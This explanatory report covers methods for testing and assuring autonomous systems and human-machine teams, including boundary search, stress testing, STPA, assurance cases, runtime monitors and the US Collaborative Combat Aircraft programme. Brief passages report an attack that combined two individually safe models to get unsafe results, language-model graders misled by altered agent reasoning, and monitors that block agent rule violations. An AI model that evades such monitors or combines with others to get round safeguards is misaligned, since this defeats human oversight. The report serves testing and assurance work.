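Testers can run thousands of simulated crews, but even a fast simulator would need billions of years to work through every possible mission of one supply robot. Testers can instead look for the situations that cause trouble. If a team fails in one situation out of 10,000, testers who pick situations at random need about 30,000 runs, by the rule of three, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. If the situations that cause near misses tend to resemble those that cause failures, a search that moves towards near misses can need far fewer runs.

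Sparrow and colleagues saw efficient searching for problem areas as one important way to deal with the explosion in the number of possible states, but warned that it might not be enough. A search produces a list of failures, whereas testers can use random trials to estimate how often the team fails.

### Searching for the edge of good performance

A machine often goes from success to failure abruptly. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, define a performance boundary as a place where a small change in the scenario makes a large difference to the result. Their software, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), looks for these boundaries in simulation so that test ranges can conduct their few live runs near them. They developed it at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and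 tried it on uncrewed underwater vehicles.

In a hypothetical test, a supply robot asks its operator to take over before a narrow bridge, and testers vary the warning time from 0 to 20 seconds. They first simulate warnings of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds. The team fails at 0 and 5 seconds and succeeds at the rest, so there is probably a boundary between 5 and 10. They then try 7.5 seconds, which succeeds, and 6.25, which fails. These seven runs narrow the boundary to between 6.25 and 7.5 seconds. Locating it as precisely with evenly spaced warning times would have taken 17 runs.

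When several factors vary, testers can't simply halve an interval. RAPT therefore fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untried scenario, the model gives an expected result and an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the scenarios already tried. RAPT scores candidate scenarios by how steeply the expected result changes there and how uncertain it is. It then simulates the high-scoring candidates, refits the model and repeats. Scoring by steepness concentrates runs near boundaries that the model already shows, while scoring by uncertainty sends some runs elsewhere in case there are other failures. For example, the team might also fail with warnings of 16 to 19 seconds because the operator acknowledges the message and goes back to other work.

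After the last run, RAPT groups the scenarios by outcome and pairs similar scenarios from different groups. The paired scenarios differ in few important ways, which helps engineers find what caused the different outcomes. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes a pair in which the vehicle could not get round a barrier in either scenario. In one, it had less time to transmit its data, so it gave up earlier and used less fuel.

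On artificial problems with known boundaries, RAPT covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half the runs that evenly spread sampling needed. In Mullins's tests, however, an improved version mapped the boundaries of a two-factor problem in under 1,000 runs but needed more than 10,000 to cover 90 per cent of the boundaries with three factors. The other methods covered only about half as much. Few test programmes could carry out 10,000 runs with real operators, so a search of this kind has to rely on simulated operators.

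Factors that make no difference also slow the search. When Mullins added up to ten of them, the basic search became little better than sampling evenly. A version that estimated each factor's influence and gave less weight to the unimportant ones lost only about 15 per cent of its precision.

That version also searched a realistic underwater mission with 18 factors, including the start time, the positions of obstacles and the order of tasks. Over about 850,000 valid runs, it sampled each of the less common boundaries at least 50 per cent more often than evenly spread sampling did, but its runs were only about 10 per cent closer to a boundary on average. Mullins had given the vehicle imperfect decision-making to produce a good mix of outcomes, so a mature system that seldom fails would be a harder test of the search.

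### From simulation to the water

In November 2017, the RAPT team took its results to the US Navy's test site at Keyport. It had simulated 120,000 scenarios but had time for only 24 runs in the water, so it chose five boundary pairs.

The simulator's tidal data had almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's speed also differed from the simulated speed. Two pairs of scenarios still behaved as predicted, although bad weather limited one of them to a single run of each scenario. In a third pair, the vehicle made the expected decision about abandoning a waypoint but then followed a different path. In the other two pairs, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the testers changed settings such as the starting battery level.

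The team had prepared for this by simulating many small variations of the chosen scenarios to see which other behaviours might appear. Mullins counts the trial as a success because every behaviour the team had targeted appeared. The trial is good evidence that boundaries found in simulation can exist in real equipment, but weaker evidence that testers can predict exactly where they lie. The vehicle worked alone, so the trial did not test whether a boundary that depends on a person would carry over from simulation to real equipment.

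People would probably make boundaries harder to find, because they can respond differently to the same situation each time. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) studied a similar problem, caused by currents and navigation errors, in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*. With enough random variation, every part of the space looked like a boundary, and the search did no better than sampling the space evenly.

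To fix this, they replaced pass or fail with continuous measures, such as how close the vehicle came to a waypoint. The software had previously paired two runs in which the vehicle made the same decisions but drifted into a forbidden area in one. With the new measures, it found pairs in which the vehicle decided to head home at different points. For the handover at the bridge, testers could record how many seconds the operator had to spare instead of only whether the robot crashed. Mullins and colleagues acknowledge that experts still have to choose the measures. The search cannot find boundaries in anything the experts don't measure.

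More recent work tries to start the search with a better model of where failures occur. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) first trains a neural network to predict failures, using tests of a stand-in agent. Testers then run the real agent in situations that the network's predictions suggest are useful to test, and use each result to correct the network. This saves runs if the two agents fail in similar situations.

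### Looking for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. A search that ignores probability may return absurd failures, such as an operator steering the wrong way throughout the mission. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a notable early use of the method by Lee and colleagues, who tested a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system by searching for the most likely flight paths that end in a mid-air collision.

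The method uses reinforcement learning. At each step of a simulated run, a program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or an unexpected turn by another aircraft. It earns points for causing a failure and loses points for choosing improbable disturbances. Over many runs, it learns which sequences of fairly probable disturbances cause failures.

Suppose a robot can leave the road after either one huge position error, which has a probability of one in a billion, or five modest errors in a row, each with a probability of one in 20. If the errors are independent, the five modest errors have a combined probability of 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, which is roughly 300 times that of the huge error. Programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The five modest errors score 5 × ln 0.05 = −15.0 and the huge one scores −20.7, so the program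 learns to choose the modest errors.

The learning method also affects which failures testers find. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), deep reinforcement learning needed fewer simulations than a method that explores a tree of possible choices, and the collisions it found were more likely to occur.

Testers can apply adaptive stress testing to a team by treating the operator's delays and mistakes as disturbances, but they then need a probability for each one. They may be able to measure how often a sensor gives a bad reading, but an operator's chance of missing an alert depends on workload and experience. If testers assume that operators miss one alert in 1,000, and operators miss one in five after a month with a reliable machine, the program will treat a common failure as rare.

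### Varying the scene and the person together

Testers usually want to know about several kinds of failure, not only the most likely one. Quality-diversity search keeps the worst example of each kind. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) applies it to a shared-control task in which a person uses a joystick to guide a robot arm towards a bottle. The robot infers from the joystick input which bottle the person probably wants and moves towards it, so both partners influence every movement.

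The researchers varied the positions of the bottles and the path along which a simulated person steered. They then sorted the scenarios into a grid. One axis was the distance between the bottles, and the other was how far the person's path departed from a straight line. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. Generate 100 random scenarios. Simulate each until the arm reaches the right bottle or ten seconds pass.
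2. Place each scenario in the grid cell that matches its two measurements. If several belong in one cell, keep the one in which the team took longest.
3. Pick a kept scenario at random and slightly shift the bottles and the points on the person's path, typically by about a centimetre or less.
4. Simulate the new scenario. Keep it if its cell is empty or if the team took longer than in the scenario already there.
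5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the total reaches 10,000 scenarios.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared this with random search and with CMA-ES, an optimiser that concentrates on the worst results it can find. In one comparison, they replaced the path measure with an estimate of how rationally the person steered. These are the average shares of grid cells that each method filled over five trials:

| Grid axes and number of bottles | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
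| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance and path deviation, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance and path deviation, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

Random search did poorly because most pairs of randomly placed bottles end up a moderate distance apart, so the search seldom tries very short or very long distances. The comparison somewhat favours MAP-Elites, since the algorithm is designed to fill cells. The researchers did not count how many distinct faults each method revealed.

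Predictably, the robot sometimes headed for the wrong bottle when the person steered erratically. But it also failed when the person steered almost perfectly, if one bottle stood directly behind the other. As the arm passed close to the near bottle on its way to the far one, the robot became overconfident that the near bottle was the target and stopped there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced the problem to a formula that sharply lowered the cost of a target once the arm was close to it. When they removed that part of the formula, the robot reached the right bottle.

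The simulated person also contributed to the failure. It pushed the joystick more gently as the arm approached each point on its path, so the robot's own movement could cancel the push. A real person could have freed the arm by pushing as hard as possible, though they would have had to work against the robot's movement.

The researchers also tested a simpler method that blends the person's command with the robot's. In one scenario, the person steered round one side of an obstacle while the robot steered round the other. Either path was safe alone, but blending them led straight into the obstacle. Testers would have missed this failure if they had tested the person and the robot separately.

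### Longer tasks and newer machines

Each of those runs lasted only a few seconds. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) extended the method to a task that takes minutes, in which a person labels packages while a robot stamps them. They trained a neural network to predict where both partners would move and how long the job would take. The search uses the network to explore thousands of scenarios quickly, simulates the promising ones in full and retrains the network on the results.

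With the same number of full simulations, the new method did better than random search in all three comparisons and better than MAP-Elites in two. In one failure, the robot inferred that the person was probably heading for one of two packages, so it moved towards a third. The person was also going to the third, so the robot had to travel all the way back to another package. In another, the robot correctly inferred the person's goal but had to stop and replan because its arm had nearly reached its joint limits.

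The new method also found failures that MAP-Elites had missed in the original bottle task. They occurred when the person steered almost perfectly and the bottles were far apart, conditions in which Fontaine and Nikolaidis had reported that the robot worked efficiently. When a search finds no failures under some conditions, it may therefore not have explored those conditions well. Unlike an unsuccessful search, formal verification can rule out a failure within a model.

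*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies the approach to newer robots, whose models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. If such a robot worked with people, testers would need to vary the people's instructions and behaviour as well as the surroundings.

### Asking how control could go wrong

Unlike these searches, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) doesn't need a simulator or a list of things to vary. It is a structured way for experts to work out how a system could cause harm, including when every component works as designed. The Department of Defense describes four steps in its guidebook, following a 2018 handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas.

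Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, and the constraints that would keep the system out of those conditions. For a remotely piloted aircraft, a loss might be injury to people on the ground, and a hazard might be that nobody is controlling the aircraft. The analysts then diagram who controls what, showing the commands that the pilot, the flight software and other controllers can give, and the feedback each receives.

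Next, they take each command in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four possibilities: a controller fails to give a necessary command, gives one that causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for the causes. An invented analysis of one command, "flight software transfers control to the pilot", might look like this:

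| Kind of unsafe action | Example during the handover | Possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | The software keeps control after its airspeed sensor freezes | It interprets the frozen reading as a steady speed |
| Given when unsafe | The software transfers control in a steep turn close to the ground | It checks the pilot's radio link but not the aircraft's position |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software lets go before the pilot is ready | It accepts a "ready" message left over from an earlier handover |
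| Too long or too short | The transfer drags on, and both partners steer for several seconds | The designers expected the pilot to wait, but the pilot's training was to act at once |

Testers can derive a test from each row. For example, they could leave an old "ready" message in the system and check whether the software still waits for the pilot. They would also analyse the pilot's command to take back control, which a pilot might delay because the display still shows "automatic" even though the software has already given up control.

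The guidebook describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023) of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. A team of experts applied STPA after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests. They found that the aircraft had inadequate protection against leaving its safe flight limits, that the software could create hazards by moving several flight controls together, and that some procedures for handing control between the person and the machine were ambiguous. They also found that the manoeuvre meant to make the switch to human control safe might itself have been unsafe.

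According to the Department of Defense, the team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. This is strong evidence that the earlier reviews missed important problems, but weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because another group of experts taking a fresh look might also have found problems. The figures also don't show how many of the issues would have caused an accident.

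The Department of Defense warns that the quality of STPA results can vary widely with the analysts' knowledge of the method and the system. If none of the analysts knows that operators answer messages while waiting for a handover, the analysis may omit that cause. STPA also does not directly estimate how probable or severe a hazard is.

STPA and automated search can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Analysts using STPA can identify factors that the simulator's designers did not think to vary, such as an outdated "ready" message or a pilot who misreads who is in control. A search can then try thousands of combinations of those factors, including timings that the analysts would not have considered.

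### What a list of failures leaves out

The failure rate in a search is a poor guide to the failure rate in service, because the search is designed to pick hard cases. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), robots safely reached their goal in only 23.1 per cent of generated tests in an L-shaped corridor, but this does not mean they would fail three times out of four in a normal corridor. The tool that generated the tests is meant to reveal unknown failures, and all eight participants in the study rated it effective or very effective at this.

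Testers can sometimes correct for oversampling hard cases by weighting each run. Suppose fog makes up 1 per cent of missions in service but 50 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. If the team fails in 100 of the 500 foggy runs and in none of the others, the raw failure rate is 10 per cent. Each foggy run should count only 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 times, so the corrected rate is 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2 per cent. To set the weights, testers have to know how likely each condition was to come up in the search and how often it occurs in service. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* combines adaptive stress testing with risk estimates.

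Patterns among the failures can also be misleading. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents on 80 customer-service tasks, using half to find rules about which conditions cause trouble and the other half to confirm them. A rule needed a stability score of at least 0.60 to qualify. The best scores were 0.37 for one model and 0.27 for the other, so the study found no rule that testers could reuse. With only 40 tasks for confirmation, it could easily have missed a real pattern, but it shows why testers should check a pattern on new cases before they redesign anything.

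A search can also turn up faults in the simulator as readily as faults in the machine. Bhatt and colleagues found failures that came from bugs in their own software. In some scenarios, the simulated arm could not reach objects that the real arm could, because the file describing the robot contained small errors. Those failures were not evidence about the robot, but they helped the researchers repair the simulator.

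Testers can answer much of this objection by replaying a failure with real equipment and people. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures they found with a real arm and joystick. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four, with a person copying the simulated person's movements. These replays show that the robot fails if somebody acts that way, but not how often anybody would. Bhatt and colleagues note that a study in which people acted freely would need a very large number of participants to observe such rare failures.

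A practical compromise is to fix the situation but let crews respond as they choose. Testers could recreate the handover that failed in simulation and run it with 30 crews who do not know what will happen, using a simulator if a live run would be dangerous. If six crews fail, the estimated failure rate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 39 per cent. If none fail, the rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Either result applies only to that situation and to crews with similar experience.

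Replays can show that a failure occurs only in the simulator, but they cannot reveal failures that the simulator is unable to produce. For example, if the simulated operator never gets bored, the search will not find a handover that fails because a real operator was bored. Testers therefore also need to give real crews some of the situations in which the search found nothing wrong.

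## What can be shown before fielding, and what must be checked in service?

Even thorough testing leaves some situations untried, so whoever decides to field a team has to act on incomplete evidence. An assurance case explains in writing why the evidence is good enough for a stated use. It consists of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from what testers have observed, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Richard and colleagues worry most about the argument. A programme can have clear claims and plenty of results without anybody asking whether the results apply to the system in service.

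In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Besides listing such activities, an assurance case would have to state what the tests must show.

### An assurance case for one crew

In an invented example, a pilot in a crewed fighter directs two autonomous aircraft that fly ahead and search for radars. The programme would like to claim that this crew and its autonomous aircraft are safe and effective. No affordable set of tests could support that, because it covers every mission, in any weather, with any pilot. The testers therefore replace it with four narrower claims:

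| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission: in a one-hour search, the team finds the radar at least 90 per cent of the time | 29 crews each flew one search, and all found it | If the true rate were below 90 per cent, 29 successes in a row would have a chance of less than 5 per cent | An enemy may hide radars better than the testers did |
| Conditions: this holds in daylight, over land, with a working data link | Simulated runs covered every pair of listed conditions, and live flights covered the hardest ones | Results barely changed between conditions, and the live flights matched the simulator | The list may leave out a condition that matters |
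| Crew training: pilots with 20 hours' practice catch at least 80 per cent of the aircraft's serious errors | Testers planted errors in simulator sessions with newly trained pilots and with pilots three months into service | Pilots did not know when an error would come, and both groups met the target | Pilots may watch more closely in a test, and complacency may take longer than three months to develop |
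| Authority: the aircraft never leave their assigned area without the pilot's approval | Engineers proved that a separate program blocks unapproved routes, and testers fed it faulty requests | Every route has to pass through that program, whatever the planning software decides | The program checks that the pilot approved the route, not that the pilot understood it |

The argument in the first row depends on using 29 different crews who resemble those in service. If three crews had flown all 29 searches, the score would look the same, but the argument would fail because repeated runs by one crew are not independent.

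Narrow claims also create work for the people who use the system. Somebody has to check before each flight that the conditions hold and the pilot has the required training. If the data link fails in mid-air, the claims no longer apply, so the aircraft need a fallback, such as flying home. Commanders will eventually want to fly at night, which the case does not cover until testers extend it.

The doubts also add up. If each of the four claims has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 per cent.

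### What 240 test practices can support

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 test practices to find out how much current methods can support when the machine is an AI agent. They counted a practice only if the source explained what it examines, at what stage and against what criterion. They sorted the practices by subject, such as robustness, security or human-machine teaming, and by stage: component tests, tests of the integrated system, and monitoring after deployment. They also held a dozen interviews with people they knew in testing, procurement and policy, which helped them interpret the documents.

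From the assumptions that agents undermine, they derived ten claims that a tester might need to support, and looked for suitable methods, including some from aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance. They concluded that documented practice does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They consider four narrower kinds of claim recoverable if the methods mature:

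- The agent is acceptable for a particular role in stated conditions (a bounded mission envelope).
- Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when its final result looks acceptable.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they take effect.
- Testers know how much the agent's behaviour varies between identical runs, so they can tell a real change from noise.

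The condition that the methods mature is demanding. To judge whole trajectories, for example, some researchers have a language model grade the record of each run. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changes the grades. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend such graders for sorting cases, not for certification.

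Variation between runs is also a problem, since seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents reported effects smaller than the normal variation. Evidence about single agents doesn't substitute for evidence about several agents together. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), two models used alone each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of malicious requests, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe results 43 per cent of the time.

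The review covered only public documents and included no experiments, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Its verdict therefore concerns what programmes can justify from documented practice and does not prove that any particular system is unsafe.

They left out human supervision, which requires experiments with people. They call it the largest remaining gap because there are no agreed criteria for the awareness, time and workload that allow an operator to intervene effectively. For a human-machine team, the crew training claim therefore has the weakest support, even though many fielding decisions depend on it. Testers can plant failures to measure how often a pilot catches an error, but somebody still has to decide whether a rate of, say, 80 per cent is enough.

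### Limits that apply during the mission

Runtime assurance reduces uncertainty about what complex software might do in untested situations. A simple, thoroughly tested program monitors the system while it runs and takes over if the system is about to break a safety limit. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system does this for a human pilot. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control.

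Suppose an autonomous aircraft must never come within 150 metres of the pilot's fighter, and it is closing at 40 metres a second. The monitor takes half a second to react, during which the gap shrinks by 20 metres. The escape manoeuvre reduces the closing speed steadily to zero over three seconds, which takes another 60 metres. If the measured distance could be wrong by 20 metres, the monitor has to take over at:

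150 + 20 + 60 + 20 = 250 metres

Testers can check that figure without understanding the planning software. But the protection fails if the distance is wrong by more than 20 metres, and it covers only hazards that engineers can express as a rule, such as "stay 150 metres away". "Do not distract the pilot at a bad moment" is hard to write as a rule. The monitor also affects the team. If pilots like to fly with the aircraft 200 metres away, the monitor will keep interrupting them, and they may turn it off.

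The same approach can limit an agent that works through software tools. In one design that Richard and colleagues describe, engineers verify a policy mathematically before deployment, and a program then checks each proposed action against it. Other designs provide only a stated probability that the agent will obey its rules. If an agent obeys them in 99.9 per cent of runs, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A low average violation rate is therefore not enough for high-consequence actions, which need a program that blocks violations.

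Task-based certification addresses a different uncertainty, whether success at one task is evidence of success at another. An authority approves the team for one named task at a time, much as a flying school might approve a trainee for solo flights before night flights. But an examiner can assume that a person who lands well at one airport will probably manage at another, whereas a learned system may depend on some detail of the first runway.

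Testers have to fly complete missions as well as approve tasks separately, because a team that passes every task may not be able to complete a whole mission. If a mission has five tasks and the team succeeds at each 98 per cent of the time, it completes all five about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵), assuming independent failures. The team can also fail between tasks, for instance when the pilot thinks the search has ended but the aircraft are still searching.

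### Evidence from service

Staged fielding starts with a few units in limited conditions and expands as evidence accumulates. It reduces uncertainty about which situations the team will meet in service and how people will behave after months of routine use, and it limits the harm from faults that the tests missed.

Suppose a hidden fault causes a dangerous failure once in 200 flights on average. A fleet of 150 aircraft that each fly ten times a month would have seven or eight such failures in the first month, unless it was grounded. Four aircraft flying at the same rate would have one about every five months. But small fleets also produce evidence slowly. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 flights without a failure, which would take four aircraft more than six years. In practice, the authority has to expand the fleet before the evidence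 is conclusive.

Monitoring shows whether the team has changed since it passed its tests. A trigger is a measured change, agreed in advance, that requires retesting. Suppose pilots overrode 5 per cent of the aircraft's proposals during the trial. With 400 proposals a month, testers would expect about 20 overrides, and random variation would rarely take the number above 33. If testers set the trigger at more than 33 overrides in a month, they have about an 86 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the override rate to 10 per cent in the first month, but only a 2 or 3 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 6 per cent.

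A monitor that recalculates the normal rate every month could miss a slow decline, because each month would look much like the one before. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend also keeping a fixed reference. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the version the authority approved, give it a sample of inputs from real missions, and compare its choices with those of the machine in service. This reveals changes in the machine but not in the pilot.

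Testers should also set a trigger for unusually few overrides, in case pilots have started approving out of habit. If overrides fall that low, testers could plant errors in a training session and count how many the pilots still catch.

Some triggers need no statistics because someone knows about the change in advance. New software, a new tool, another agent on the team or a different division of authority can invalidate part of the assurance case. Retesting everything after every update would be impractical, so Richard and colleagues point to how the US Food and Drug Administration handles changes to medical devices. A manufacturer submits a plan that describes certain future changes and how it will check them, and the agency approves the plan in advance. Changes outside the plan need a new review.

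Expiry dates cover changes that no monitor detects. If testers have followed pilots for only three months, they might let the crew training claim expire after three months of service and renew it when a new sample of pilots has passed. The date is partly a matter of judgement, because crews spend their time on repeated tests if it is too early, and the authority relies on evidence about pilots who no longer work the same way if it is too late.

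### What the rules require

In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate can depend on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Weapons must pass realistic developmental and operational tests, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. If a weapon's way of operating changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. The directive would generally not cover an unarmed supply robot or planning agent.

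The Pentagon's operational test office, which is independent of the programmes it examines, issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. The manual covers the planning of operational and live-fire tests. The latter examine the lethality of weapons and how well systems survive attack.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and to end its contractor support. He said that a review had found redundant and non-essential work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The order left fewer independent experts to examine test plans and question results, just as autonomous systems were making both harder to judge. The law still requires major weapon programmes to complete operational testing before full-rate production,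 and the services' own test organisations still run the trials, so the main loss is outside scrutiny.

British rules rely more explicitly on the assurance case. Defence Standard 00-056 calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, so the case cannot simply claim that the system is safe in general. Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds requirements for AI throughout its life and makes named senior officers responsible for applying them. A 2026 ministry text, which Richard and colleagues cite, describes test and evaluation as a way to understand and improve systems as well as to assure that they are safe and fit for purpose.

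Neither country's rules specify how often a pilot must catch an aircraft's errors or how long evidence about a crew remains valid, so each programme has to set and defend those figures.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is buying autonomous jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics makes one model, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes the other, the YFQ-44A (the production versions drop the Y). The Air Force awarded production contracts for both in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes both aircraft as meeting "rigorous mission requirements" and ready for full-scale manufacturing.

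The Air Force chose its CCA drone wingmen before it chose the software that would fly their missions. Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, report that Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were still competing to supply the software. The Air Force calls this approach "software sold separately", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. It wants software it can update easily and run on different aircraft.

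Most of the publicly reported work with crews came after the contracts. By September, the YFQ-44A had flown beside F-35s, but Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed teaming (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). In October, an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time. The pilot gave it high-level directives (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). This matters for the team because F-22 pilots will be the first to direct these aircraft from the air, according to Trevithick (2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*).

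Other trials concentrated on the machines. Stassis's *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026) reports that in November, Shield AI's software flew several of the aircraft in formation for the first time and had them carry out long-range air combat tactics. The YFQ-44A fired a missile in July and the YFQ-42A in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) notes that both shots were taken over the Mojave Desert at digital targets. The shots are evidence that the aircraft can release a missile in flight, but not that a busy pilot would choose the right target for it.

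The first large exercise with crewed fighters, Emerald Flag, was due in December. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two aircraft of each model flew from Nevada to Florida for it. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the unit preparing the aircraft for service, said in September that it would be the first live attempt at a complete chain of tasks with them. He expected small exercises of this kind to build pilots' trust, and considered those lessons as valuable as finding out whether the radio works.

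Trust is worth studying, but more trust is not necessarily better. In the RoboLeader experiment, the participants who used the agent best trusted it least. Testers at Emerald Flag would therefore need to record whether pilots rejected the aircraft's bad decisions as well as whether they felt confident in its decisions.

It may be hard for outsiders to find out how reliably a pilot and these aircraft work together. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would "provide limited details" after the exercise and would not discuss test plans or desired outcomes beforehand. So far, it has mainly announced firsts. It does not appear to have published how many attempts each trial involved, how often pilots corrected the aircraft, or how heavy the pilots' workload was. It has good reasons to hide weaknesses from adversaries, and it may have much better evidence than it has released, but the public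 record is not enough to judge the team's reliability.

The production decision did not need all of that evidence. Testers can measure an aircraft's range, handling and cost before anybody settles how a pilot will direct it, and US law allows limited production before operational testing is complete. Because the Air Force buys the software separately, it can also correct some faults without replacing the aircraft. However, testers can learn little from one company's software about how pilots will work with another's. If the Air Force changes software supplier, the evidence about the airframe mostly remains valid, but testers have to repeat much of the work with crews.

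### The dispute over early fielding

Supporters of early fielding argue that some evidence exists only in service. A test range cannot reproduce months of ordinary work, with its boredom, improvisation and staff changes. Some effects may also appear only at scale. In *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, Oliverio (2026) reports that two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that autonomy begins to matter when an army has enough machines to change how a whole brigade fights. A trial with one robot cannot show that change. Waiting also has risks, because soldiers continue to do dangerous work that a machine might have done.

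Testing can also be slower than it needs to be. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to autonomous systems, because a crash with nobody aboard poses a different risk to life. It also recommends that operators work with developers from early in a programme, when changes are cheapest. That would provide some evidence about the team well before fielding.

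Critics object that early fielding moves the risk from the test programme to operators and bystanders. An uncrewed aircraft can still hit the fighter beside it or fall on someone below. Trevithick and Altman cite an Air Force general's warning that pilots could be overwhelmed by data while controlling these aircraft, and Marines' warning that avoiding collisions with crewed aircraft remains a challenge. Pilots at least know they are taking part, but the pedestrian whom Uber's test car killed on a public road had not agreed to be part of the company's testing.

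Starting early does not reliably save time either. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined an acquisition route intended to deliver prototypes or usable systems within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the route with immature technology. Of eight programmes on the route whose technology GAO examined, seven still had immature technology. GAO recommended that programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

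GAO's findings only partly support the critics. They concern delay more than injury, and they include no separate assessment of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. GAO also favours delivering a basic but useful product early and improving it in steps. It objects to starting with technology that isn't ready, a position compatible with fielding a narrow, well-tested capability soon.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what early users are allowed to do and whether anyone can still act on what they learn. The case for early fielding is strong when a few trained crews use the machine away from the public, independent limits constrain its actions, and an official has the authority to stop the fielding. The case is weak when nobody records overrides and near misses, because operators then take the risk without producing the evidence meant to justify it.

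Large orders make bad results harder to act on. Grounding 150 aircraft could leave squadrons without aircraft that their plans depend on, whereas grounding four might spoil an exercise. The Air Force wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and, according to Trevithick and Altman, at least 500 by 2032. Mehta and Marrow report that money for the first production lot depended on the fiscal 2027 budget, so early results with crews could still influence how many aircraft the Air Force buys and how quickly. For that to happen, the Air Force would have to decide in advance which results would make it slow its purchases.
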